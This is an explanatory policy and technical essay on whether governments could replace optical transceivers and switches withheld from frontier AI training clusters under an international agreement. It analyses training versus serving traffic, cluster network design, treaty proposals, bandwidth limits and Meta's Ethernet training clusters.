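# Replacing withheld optical transceivers and network switches from commercial supply

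## What the network of a training cluster is made of, and why it might be withheld

A training cluster is a large group of computers working together on one AI model. Each computer holds several accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors. A dedicated network connects tens of thousands of these accelerators so that they behave like a single machine. The network is made up mostly of optical transceivers and switches. An optical transceiver is a small pluggable module at the end of a fibre that converts electrical signals into light and back. A switch is a box with many ports that forwards data between computers.

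An international agreement to halt or limit the training of the most capable ("frontier") models could use this dependence. Inspectors would remove the transceivers and switches from the largest clusters and store them under seal. The accelerators would stay in place and could still work in small groups to answer users' requests, but a government that wanted to resume a large training run would first have to restore the network. The delay would depend partly on the commercial market, because the same parts are on general sale and the government might buy, divert or build replacements instead of using the sealed ones.

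### Training traffic and serving traffic

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the accelerators run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The list of these corrections, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model.

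A single copy of the model would take far too long to process the trillions of words used in training, so developers run many copies side by side, each on different text. At every step, the copies add their gradients together so that they all make the same change. This arrangement, called data parallelism, still requires a great deal of communication, although *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes it as the simplest way to spread training over many chips and the one that needs the least communication.

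Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, shows how many GPUs training can require. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that about a hundred Nvidia H100 GPUs have enough memory for the parameters, the gradients and the other records kept for each parameter during training. Finishing in a reasonable time takes many more. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for 15.6 trillion tokens. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs some 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so finishing in 60 days takes about 18,500 of them. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

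*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that, for the same model with 128 GPUs per copy, each copy sends about 812 gigabytes of gradients and receives the same amount in every training step, which lasts about six seconds. The text that the copy processes in that step comes to only 278 kilobytes. Compressing gradients or exchanging them less often can greatly reduce the gradient traffic, which matters for anyone trying to set a bandwidth limit.

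*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) puts the number of collective exchanges in a typical training step in the hundreds, because each layer of the model produces its own. Much of this communication can overlap with computation, but every copy of the model still has to wait for the summed gradients, so the slowest transfer sets the pace for all of them. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) report in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* that a single faulty transceiver cut the speed of a 50,000-GPU job at OpenAI by about a quarter for a minute.

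Serving a finished model is different because its parameters no longer change, so there are no gradients to share. Meta's published set-up for serving Llama 3.1 405B uses 16 H100s in two servers. A company with more users runs more such groups. Xu and colleagues note that the groups are generally independent, so one normally needs no data from another to produce its next word. Cutting every cable between the groups would leave each one working, provided that requests could still reach it and answers could still get out.

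Within a group, the chips do exchange data constantly, and groups are growing. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide much of the model into specialised blocks and send each token to only a few of them. The blocks sit on different accelerators, so token data has to move between them. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, the smallest reported unit for processing users' prompts is 32 GPUs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. By the memory rule that Xu and colleagues use, it would need about 39 of Nvidia's B200 chips just to hold its parameters at two bytes each, and more in practice. That is far more than the eight GPUs in an ordinary server, but a frontier training run uses several hundred times as many. This difference between tens and tens of thousands of chips makes the network a plausible place to intervene.

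### The path of one piece of data

Araujo and colleagues describe very large clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft, on which recent ChatGPT models were trained, and two small test clusters with parts from other makers. Together, these descriptions show which parts gradient data passes through on its way from a GPU in one rack to a GPU in another.

An accelerator, which in the large clusters is an Nvidia GB200, first sends its data to a network card, which splits the data into packets and addresses them. Each accelerator usually has its own card. The large clusters use Nvidia's ConnectX-8, and of the two test clusters, one uses AMD's Pollara and the other Broadcom's Thor Ultra. Cards may become hard to separate from the accelerators they serve. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) report in *HCCL* that Meta's MTIA 300 accelerator has its network hardware on the chip package, so that hardware could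 not be removed without removing the accelerator too. This is one reason for a removal scheme to target the transceivers and switches further along the network.

The signal goes from the card to a transceiver, which plugs into a metal cage at the edge of the server. A small processor inside the module cleans up the electrical signal, and a laser sends it down the fibre as light. Chinese firms such as InnoLight and Eoptolink make these modules, as does Coherent in the United States. Modules differ mainly in reach. In 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that the cheaper multi-mode modules reach about 50 metres. Single-mode modules, which reach 500 metres to 2 kilometres, could cost two and a half times as much, and modules for longer distances across a campus more than ten times as much.

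At the other end of the fibre, a second transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal in a leaf switch, which connects a group of neighbouring servers. The switch is built around a switch chip. Araujo and colleagues used Nvidia's Spectrum chips and Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, and ran Arista's network software on some of the Broadcom-based switches. A current chip of this class forwards 51.2 terabits a second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits a second each.

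If the receiving GPU is connected to the same leaf switch, the data goes straight down to it. Otherwise the leaf switch sends the data up to a spine switch, which connects leaf switches to one another, and the spine switch sends it down to the right leaf. From there it passes through a transceiver and network card to the receiving GPU. The route through the spine uses three switches, four fibres and eight transceivers, one at each end of every fibre. In tests by Araujo and colleagues, a two-byte message took 6.5 microseconds through the spine and 5.1 within one leaf.

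This layered arrangement is a fat tree when the upper layers have enough capacity to give every accelerator full bandwidth to every other. Larger sites may need more layers. Meta's network for over 100,000 GPUs has three layers inside each building, plus links between buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with two GPUs in the same rack, delays are 7 times longer between racks in the same zone, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings. Meta also oversubscribes the links between zones and between buildings, meaning that the layer below could use 2.8 times the capacity they provide. A frontier cluster can therefore work without full bandwidth everywhere, so a government refitting one would not have to replace every part it lost.

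All four clusters that Araujo and colleagues tested run on Ethernet, a standard for which many firms supply equipment. The main alternative is InfiniBand, a market that Nvidia dominates.

Some links don't use a removable transceiver. Copper cables work over distances of less than about three metres, so the first hop can do without optics if the leaf switch is in the same rack as the servers. Co-packaged optics place the optical parts right beside the switch chip or accelerator, which avoids the 15 to 30 centimetres of electrical wiring that, according to SemiAnalysis, separate a chip from its pluggable module today. If a switch uses co-packaged optics, an inspector would have to remove the whole switch.

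### What stays behind when the cables come out

The parts described so far belong to the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster. A second, much faster network, called the scale-up network, links accelerators to each other. In older designs it linked the eight GPUs of one server. In Nvidia's NVL72 it links 72 GPUs in a rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, a 2026 study that ran experiments on an NVL72, describes a rack with 18 trays of processors and 9 trays of switches, in which every GPU is wired to each of the 18 switch chips. Nvidia calls these links NVLink. They carry about 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction, compared with 100 gigabytes a second for an 800-gigabit network card.

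NVLink in this rack runs over copper. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, count 5,184 copper cables inside the rack and 72 pluggable ports leading out, one for each GPU. If an inspector emptied those ports and took away the switches behind them, the rack would still be a complete 72-GPU computer, but it would be disconnected from its neighbours. This is convenient if the rack is meant to keep serving models. But the groups of accelerators that would stay connected after such a removal are getting bigger, so a government would have fewer of them to reconnect. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 accelerators in one scale-up network, and *ScaleWire*, a 2026 paper on simulating such networks, cites a specification that allows 1,024. However, a scale-up network that spans many racks may itself depend on fibre and pluggable modules, which would make it harder to separate what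 inspectors can unplug from what they have to leave.

A third network, the front-end network, loads data and connects the servers to storage and the outside world. It has to stay if the accelerators are to serve users. It is slower, but developers do train over it. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm trained across several InfiniBand islands over front-end Ethernet, and that Google does the same between its largest groups of chips. If an agreement emptied the scale-out ports but left a high-capacity front-end network in place, part of the substitute for the scale-out network would already be installed.

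### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The idea of storing a part so that the whole takes longer to use comes from nuclear arms control, where it is called de-alerting. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, proposed that the United States and Russia lengthen the time needed to prepare their missiles for launch, so that a false alarm could not set off a war within minutes. In 1991 President George Bush had already stood down the American bombers that were ready to take off at a few minutes' warning, and crews unloaded and stored their weapons. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, estimates that flipping a safety switch inside each missile silo would delay a launch by about 24 hours, keeping warheads in neighbouring silos by days to weeks, and moving them to depots by weeks to months. The usual objection is that in a crisis both sides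 would race to re-arm. A study presented in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report* argues that a race lasting three months is much preferable to one lasting three hours, because leaders would have time to think.

Withheld network equipment would work like stored warheads, with a depot, seals and a delay that gives other governments time to respond. A state that wants its warheads back can get them only from the depot, so Blair could ask for an exact count of stored warheads and focus almost entirely on the depot. Transceivers, however, can be bought commercially. Factories make them by the million, and the prices listed in *ACOS*, a 2026 paper on cheap optical switches, run from $650 for a module that reaches 100 metres to $1,200 for one that reaches 2 kilometres. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel suggested electronic seals to confirm that nobody had replaced a component removed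 from a missile. A seal on an empty network port could likewise reveal a replacement, but it would not slow down a government that had decided to break the agreement openly and had already ordered the parts.

### Four lengths of time

Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on how retrieval time compares with substitution time. *Retrieval time* is how long a government needs to take back the withheld equipment, either by withdrawing lawfully and waiting out a notice period or by breaking into the depot. *Substitution time* is how long it needs to get enough replacements from elsewhere. In both cases it also needs *installation time* to fit and cable the parts and test the network once they are on site. *Breakout time* is the total time from the decision to break the agreement to a working frontier training cluster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, uses "breakout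 time" more broadly, for the time an actor would need to carry out any prohibited AI activity.

If installation takes equally long on both routes, then

breakout time = the shorter of retrieval time and substitution time + installation time.

If inspectors only unplugged a cluster's cables and left them on the floor, restoring the cluster would take just the installation time. Storing the parts elsewhere adds the first term, which is the time needed to get parts by the quicker route, either seizing the originals or buying replacements. Suppose a well-guarded depot on foreign soil could resist seizure for a year, but suppliers could deliver replacements in six weeks. Storage would then add six weeks to the delay, and strengthening the depot would not increase it.

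The formula makes a few simplifications that favour one route or the other. Retrieved parts fit the racks they came from, whereas replacements may need different cables, settings or software and so could take longer to install. A government can also mix its sources and use the spare components that data centres keep on site to deal with failures. Technicians may be able to install parts from the first crates while later ones are still in transit. Installation is slow in any case. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly, because of the number of fragile optical cables and the share of them that turn out to be faulty.

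The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on how such agreements might end. If the owner of an intact building full of accelerators couldn't replace the withheld network parts for that long, it would lose much of the head start the building gives it, but a two-week delay would take away very little.

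## The proposals to limit or remove networking equipment

Proposals to govern AI through the links between accelerators began with limits on the accelerators themselves. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues suggested that manufacturers sell AI chips in a "fixed set", or pod, whose chips exchange data at full speed with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. The owner could run a model on one pod but would find it very hard to join hundreds of pods into a training cluster.

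*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. The manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only to the others in its pod. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they detect one. In a looser version, the "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that tries to connect to it, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of permitted connections. Maintenance is difficult, especially when the set of chips is fixed, because chips and network parts in large clusters fail regularly. The paper leaves open how an owner could securely replace a broken one.

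A restriction that manufacturers build in at the factory also doesn't affect accelerators already in data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose restricting the equipment between pods instead of the chips. Their main design is a network device with a physical selector. One position allows ordinary high-speed traffic, for example 400 gigabits a second, and the other allows about one megabit a second. Inspectors and security cameras can check the position without seeing the model, the data or the code. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible in less than two years. They write that plugging and unplugging cables would also work but may not be a good long-term solution. Removing the transceivers and switches and storing them under seal would be stricter than either measure.

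### How slow the connection has to be

Scher and Thiergart calculate an example limit for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They consider a pod of 128 H100s, which held one copy of the model for most of Meta's training run. Exchanging that copy's 812 gigabytes of gradients in every 6.2-second step requires 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

The serving estimate starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs can process about 5,000 tokens of users' text a second, a rate at which 128 GPUs would process 40,000. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can be encoded in 17 bits, and the incoming text amounts to 85 kilobytes a second. The answers need only about a fifth of that bandwidth, because the model generates text more slowly than it processes it. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

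A limit almost anywhere in that range would cripple training as Meta did it. But developers can also train with far less communication, and Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes a second. They want even such a run to take about 100 times as long as it would on a fast network, so they suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 megabit a second (Mb/s). A 60-day run with reduced communication would then take more than 16 years. In an ordinary run, a single exchange of gradients would take 75 days.

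A government might instead give each pod a different group of the model's layers and pass intermediate results from pod to pod. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, for a model designed for this, the limit would allow 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

The limit also hinders serving. A model's parameters take up as much space as its gradients, so loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days too. Scher and Thiergart propose letting operators turn the selector to the fast position occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, which requires leaving the fast equipment in the building. An agreement that removed this equipment would have to provide another route for loading models, and that route could also carry training traffic. Loading Llama in an hour takes about 225 megabytes a second, 17 times what Scher and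 Thiergart estimate low-communication training needs.

An ordinary 1-gigabit Ethernet cable can carry nearly ten times as much data per second as such a run needs. Scher and Thiergart also worry about hidden radio links, because 500 Mb/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. If a government could train frontier models this way, it could use replacements much slower than the 800-gigabit parts in today's largest clusters.

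### A test on four GPUs

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version of the mechanism under Scher's supervision. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link and installed software on both servers to record how much data crossed the link. They then trained two small language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, across the servers, and separately served models that produced text, images and video.

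Training averaged between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second over the link, while serving text averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that, on their equipment, a limit of 1 megabyte a second would separate the two. Scher and Thiergart had feared that images and video would need too much bandwidth, but both stayed under this limit once the models had loaded. Images came closest, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. Video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. A low-communication training run sent about 100 gigabytes instead of more than 10 terabytes, but in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the software easily detected.

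A byte is eight bits, so this limit is eight times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested. The image test would have exceeded their limit, and a calculation by Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggests that text might too. They estimate that existing hardware can process up to about 10,000 tokens a second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At that speed, about 30 times the speed in the Llama example, a group of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for text. The gradients need about 134 gigabytes a second, only slightly more than Llama's.

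Faster serving has thus narrowed the gap between training and serving from 1.5 million times to roughly 100,000. If low-communication training again cuts the communication that training needs by a factor of 10,000, the gap falls to about ten times. A limit loose enough for serving would then slow such a run about tenfold, well short of the hundredfold target. Compression could restore some of the gap, since Scher and Thiergart expect that a token could take less than one bit, compared with 16 in the DeepSeek estimate.

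Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their set-up bears little resemblance to a real data centre. The party under inspection runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could easily falsify the readings. The software also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so some of its alerts can miss short bursts. The text model fitted into a single server, so there was little reason for data to cross the link. If a frontier model were spread over many servers, inspectors would have to draw the boundary around all of them.

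Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the more successful ones. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which produces network traffic similar to that of serving a model to users. If bandwidth limits would not prevent reinforcement learning, removing the network would delay the initial training of a new model much more than the further training of an existing one.

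### How easily a government could undo a limit

Scher and Thiergart treat the reversibility of their scheme as both a merit and a weakness. If large training runs became safe, operators could switch the fast network back on, and an agreement that is easy to leave may be easier to sign. But a government that changed its mind could restore its clusters just as quickly. They cite the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of such a change. They conclude that restrictions meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than network equipment. However, they doubt that controls built into chips would last that long either, because a determined government could eventually make its own chips.

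With the selector design, breakout takes little longer than turning the selectors. Storing the equipment elsewhere can fix this, but only if replacements are hard to get. Scher and Thiergart call for monitoring the supply chain for interconnect equipment to ensure that nobody has tampered with the approved slow cables to make them faster. This monitoring wouldn't stop a government from buying ordinary fast cables.

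### Trade rules written for chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the number used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Accelerators would stay in monitored data centres, where they could continue to run existing models.

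Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, along with accelerators, power supplies and cooling. Operators must therefore power off networking equipment, like other AI hardware, if inspectors can't be confident about its use. The coalition's technical body may also restrict the bandwidth between chips. However, the rules on making and selling hardware mostly use the narrower term "AI chips".

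| Provision in the draft | Accelerators | Transceivers and switches |
|---|---|---|
| Register of clusters, updated every 90 days | Location, type, quantity and serial numbers | Listed as "associated interconnects" |
| Approval of transfers | Required, with 14 days' notice | Not required |
| Monitoring of production | From fabrication to installation | Only if a later annex includes them as "relevant hardware" |
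| Sales between members | Tracked, with approval presumed | No restriction |
| Sales to non-members | Refusal presumed | Authorisation required for advanced chips; status of finished equipment unclear |
| Limit on annual production | Possible | None |

The authorisation rule for non-members covers any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. This includes current switch chips, though the draft doesn't specify whether a finished switch counts as a chip. Either way, a government that planned to leave could build up its stock first, because members may sell each other non-AI chips freely and the rule would apply to it only after it had left.

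Scher and colleagues propose the production limit because spare capacity for making AI chips could allow a rapid breakout. The same reasoning would apply to transceivers and switches if an agreement relied on their absence to delay breakout, but this draft agreement does not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could be quick if accelerators stay in place, and might take a decade or more if the accelerators and their supply chain were scrapped. They accept the shorter time to keep existing AI services running, and rely on verification and enforcement to deal with violations. Storing the network parts would be a compromise between keeping the accelerators in place and scrapping them, but nobody in this debate has yet had to calculate how long it would delay breakout.

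Their focus on chips has a practical basis. Few companies can make an AI chip, according to the notes to the draft, which also appear on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for them. Inspecting a handful of sites would therefore cover most of the supply.

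Other proposals have the same emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that five include limits on bandwidth or latency. The restrictions on acquiring hardware apply to chips, chipmaking equipment, and access to cloud computing, and none specifically targets network equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on preventing the acquisition of new resources, but by resources they mean accelerators.

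American export rules for AI chips have also moved away from networking. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, stopped using interconnect bandwidth to identify restricted chips. It kept a threshold for computing performance and added one for performance density.

Controls on the network parts themselves would affect many more buyers, because hospitals, banks and telephone companies use switches and transceivers too. One of the unsolved problems O'Gara and colleagues list is how to enforce restrictions through network equipment without disrupting its other uses.

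## Meta's twin clusters: whether ordinary Ethernet can replace a specialised network

If frontier training required InfiniBand, a government replacing withheld switches would depend on Nvidia, and other governments could block it by pressuring that one company. Ethernet switches come from many suppliers, but in early 2024 it was unclear whether Ethernet could handle a frontier training run. Meta found out by building two clusters of 24,576 H100 GPUs, one with InfiniBand and one with Ethernet.

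### Why Meta built both

Both networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes data into another computer's memory without involving the processor. InfiniBand has this built in. On Ethernet, a standard called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) wraps the same messages in ordinary packets, so training software written for one network can run on the other with few changes.

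In an engineering post, Meta (2024) describes the choice between Ethernet and InfiniBand as difficult. Meta had run RoCE (Ethernet-based) clusters for four years, but the largest had only about 4,000 GPUs. Its InfiniBand research clusters had reached 16,000 GPUs, but Meta had not integrated them closely with its production systems. It designed the new Ethernet cluster to be quick to build, and the InfiniBand cluster to give every GPU full bandwidth to every other. After tuning, the two performed equally well on large training jobs, although the post gives no figures. Meta trained smaller Llama 3 models on InfiniBand and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on Ethernet.

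*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) adds that Ethernet let Meta reuse its existing data-centre designs and tools, and that several vendors supported the equipment. Both advantages would also help a government that had to rebuild a network quickly.

### The network behind Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three layers of switches. Each rack held two servers with eight GPUs each and a Minipack2, a switch whose design Meta had shared through the Open Compute Project, an industry group. The middle layer joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs with full bandwidth between them, and the top layer joined eight pods into the cluster. The other main switch was the Arista 7800, a large modular model. Each GPU had a 400-gigabit connection. According to Gangidi and colleagues, Meta's design uses copper cables to link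 the servers to the rack switch, so only the layers above need transceivers.

Meta deliberately limited the top layer to one-seventh of full bandwidth, an oversubscription ratio of 7:1. With 400-gigabit links, full bandwidth would have required 24,576 links at the top instead of about 3,500, and about 42,000 more transceivers.

The training run used up to 16,384 GPUs, more than five pods can hold, so some of its traffic had to cross the thin top layer. Meta kept the calculations that need constant communication within individual servers, and sent the gradients exchanged between copies of the model over the longest distances, because that exchange can run in the background. Scher and Thiergart estimate the gradient traffic for this model at about 1 gigabyte a second per GPU. A 400-gigabit card can carry 50 gigabytes a second, and the top layer had room for about 7 per GPU if all of them sent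 at once. The real margin was smaller, since gradients travel in bursts and share the links with other traffic, but the spare capacity helps to explain why Meta could economise on that layer.

Utilisation, the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed used for training, was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this drop to smaller batches of text per copy of the model. A stage with much longer texts reached 38%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports about 44% on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs with InfiniBand. The models and cluster sizes differ too much for a fair comparison, but nothing in these figures suggests that Ethernet held Meta back.

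### The work of tuning

The clusters did not perform this well at first. In a test where many GPUs exchanged data at once, small clusters immediately reached more than 90% of the expected bandwidth, but large ones ranged from 10% to 90% (Meta, 2024). Meta brought the large clusters above 90% by changing where its scheduler placed jobs, how the network chose routes, and how Nvidia's communication library divided up the data.

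Routing was a large part of the problem. A switch normally chooses among equal routes by applying a formula to each data stream's addresses. This spreads thousands of small streams evenly, but training produces a few enormous ones, and two of them may share a link while another sits idle. Meta tried fixed routes early on, but they slowed training by more than 30% when jobs filled only part of a rack. Gangidi and colleagues describe three remedies. Meta first doubled the network capacity above the rack switches, which worked. Later it used a central controller to plan routes, and cut the surplus capacity from 100% to 12.5% without losing performance. For its largest clusters it chose a simpler method, splitting each stream into several and reprogramming the switches to tell them apart, which made one common operation up to 40% faster. A government with plenty of switches could copy the first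 remedy and save engineering time, but one short of switches would need one of the software methods.

Congestion control, which slows senders when queues build up, caused further trouble. The usual method for RoCE is DCQCN. When Meta moved to 400-gigabit equipment, it turned DCQCN off after finding that new firmware in the network cards had introduced bugs into it. Instead, Meta used the communication library to make each sender wait for the receiver's permission. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) suggests that the congestion control method matters more than the choice between InfiniBand and Ethernet. In its simulations of four models serving users through a single 400-gigabit switch, the two standards finished within 3% of each other under the same congestion control. Ethernet with DCQCN took 24–36% longer.

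Other faults were harder to foresee. The communication library was built for round trips of less than 10 microseconds, but on Meta's network they took about 22. Network cards sometimes sent zero-byte messages, which InfiniBand supports but Ethernet switches don't. One new cluster ran slowly because its switches had a different software version from the others, and performance recovered when engineers reinstalled the older version. Operators who install unfamiliar switches should expect similar problems, which take time to diagnose.

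Tuning the network and the library together more than doubled communication speed in many of Meta's tests. The effect on training is smaller, because much of the communication happens while the GPUs are calculating. Si and colleagues report that Meta's rewrite of the library for Llama 4 shortened training steps by up to 12%. A poorly tuned replacement could therefore still be useful, unless its faults stopped the run. Even on Meta's tuned network, switches and cables accounted for 8.4% of the interruptions listed for Llama 3.1 405B.

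Meta learned much of this over several years. A government today would start further ahead than Meta did, because Meta has published the methods and the code of its newer library. If the government had trained models on the same cluster before the agreement, it might also have engineers who already knew it.

### Ethernet in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, DeepSeek's engineers concluded in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that RoCE could not yet fully meet the needs of large AI systems. They recommended InfiniBand for its lower delays, although it costs much more. By May 2026, however, Ethernet connected all of OpenAI's largest GB200 training clusters, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). xAI's Colossus also runs on Ethernet.

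Switch chips from different manufacturers have also become easier to mix. Meta (2025) describes switches of the same capacity with chips from Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, all running Meta's own operating software. The Nvidia switch reuses the system design of the Broadcom one. Araujo and colleagues report that one OpenAI production cluster contains both Nvidia and Broadcom switches.

OpenAI's clusters use the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol. The sending network card spreads each transfer over hundreds of routes and stops using any that lose packets, so the switches no longer have to find routes around failures. OpenAI's version gives the switches fixed instructions in a format that Arista and others had to add to their software, but Araujo and colleagues designed MRC to work with ordinary routing too.

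Meta's newer protocol, MetaRoCE, needs even less from the switches. They only have to mark packets when queues build up and spread traffic over equal routes, and Meta (2026) notes that every switch already has both functions. In a test on 64 servers with AMD GPUs, MetaRoCE kept about 86% of its throughput when the network lost 1% of packets. Mediocre switches might lose some packets, but this would matter far less than it did in 2024.

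These protocols weaken the case for withholding only transceivers and switches, because the network cards that now do the difficult work would stay in the servers. Inspectors could also remove the cards if they are separate from the accelerators. The protocols weaken the case less for older clusters. Araujo and colleagues list only recent cards that support MRC, such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8, and Meta ran its test on programmable AMD cards. An H100 cluster with older cards might still need the kind of tuning Meta did for Llama 3.

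### What a replacement has to match

Replacement switches must work with the cards in the servers. Many of Nvidia's ConnectX cards can use either InfiniBand or Ethernet, and the operator selects one in the card's settings. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* discusses the ConnectX-8 as an InfiniBand card, while OpenAI runs the same card on Ethernet. A government that lost its InfiniBand switches could therefore often install Ethernet ones and keep its cards. The software need not be an obstacle either, since Meta's library handles InfiniBand and RoCE through the same component.

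Transceivers follow common standards for their shape, electrical connection and light signal, so a switch from one maker can generally use modules from another, as long as they fit its sockets and suit the fibre. Meta's 800-gigabit switches use a format called OSFP, but OSFP modules for switches have cooling fins and those for network cards often have a flat top, so a module made for one may not fit the other. At 400 gigabits, a DR4 module uses four pairs of fibres, while an FR4 module sends four colours of light over a single pair. Both ends of a link must use the same scheme, and the fibre in the building must suit it. Replacing modules in matched pairs ensures that the two ends match, but the building may still need new fibre, which would add to installation time.

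Vendors also test and approve particular combinations of equipment. Some switches reject unapproved modules unless the operator overrides the check. Nvidia's Spectrum-X, an Ethernet system for AI, requires Nvidia switches and network cards that Nvidia has validated for it, according to *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025). If a government replaced the switches with another maker's, it would probably lose Spectrum-X's special features and have to use ordinary RoCE on the cards.

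A cluster that moved from InfiniBand to ordinary Ethernet could also lose in-network reduction, in which Nvidia's InfiniBand switches add gradients together as the data passes through. Each GPU then sends its gradients once and receives the total. Without in-network reduction, the usual method has each GPU send nearly twice as much data. Ordinary Ethernet switches only forward packets, so the operator would need up to twice the bandwidth for this operation or would have to accept slower exchanges. Meta's results with Llama 3.1 405B suggest that a frontier training run can succeed without in-network reduction.

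The network's layout can also change. DeepSeek rewired its cluster to compare two designs. In the first, each of a server's eight GPUs connected to its own separate network, called a plane. In the second, all eight connected to a single shared network. When training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with the first design and 272.5 billion with the second. Araujo and colleagues split each network card's connection across several planes, which lets two layers of switches serve about 131,000 GPUs. They calculate that, at full bandwidth, this design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network. A government whose network cards supported such a design might need considerably fewer parts than inspectors had taken away.

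### What a thinner network costs

How much bandwidth a government could do without depends on the model it trains. Gangidi and colleagues found that the operations for summing and collecting gradients tolerate oversubscription. All-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, need full bandwidth. Llama 3.1 405B mostly avoids these exchanges, but mixture-of-experts models use them to move tokens between experts. Meta's next generation, Llama 4, consists of mixture-of-experts models, and Meta reduced the oversubscription between zones from 7:1 to 2.8:1 for its larger training cluster. Si and colleagues give a more general reason for the change, which is that it supports training at larger scale.

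*Scaling Intelligence* (2025) models a mixture of experts similar to GPT-4 on 8,192 GPUs. When fast links connected GPUs only within groups of eight, performance differed by 30% between scale-out networks of 100 and 200 gigabytes a second. Once a group was large enough to hold all the experts that had to communicate, traffic on the scale-out network took less than 1% of the running time. Racks such as the NVL72 therefore make a low-bandwidth replacement network more practical, because inspectors would leave the racks' internal links in place.

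DeepSeek adapted the model itself. Each token in DeepSeek-V3 goes to eight specialised experts, which could be in eight different servers, but the developers limited them to at most four. They also halved the data sent to the experts by using numbers with fewer digits. A government could do the same for a new model, though changing a partly trained one would be harder.

Direct measurements of training at lower bandwidth come from much smaller systems. *TRANSIT* (2026) compares training with 400 and 100 gigabits a second per network card. Training on the faster network was 1.5 times as fast with one method of dividing up the work, on 24 GPUs, and 2.4 times as fast with another, on 16. If those ratios held for a frontier cluster, a 60-day run would take 90 to 144 days with a quarter of the bandwidth. Software can reduce this slowdown. *TRANSIT* ran the same work on eight GPUs by keeping some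 of the data in the servers' ordinary memory, and the ratios fell to 1.3 and 1.5.

Some results for thin networks look much better than this but depend on conditions that a frontier run would not meet. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports an average slowdown of less than 0.3% with 16:1 oversubscription on a 2,048-GPU cluster. It does this by moving jobs between servers so that fewer of them span several racks, which would not help a single job that fills the whole cluster.

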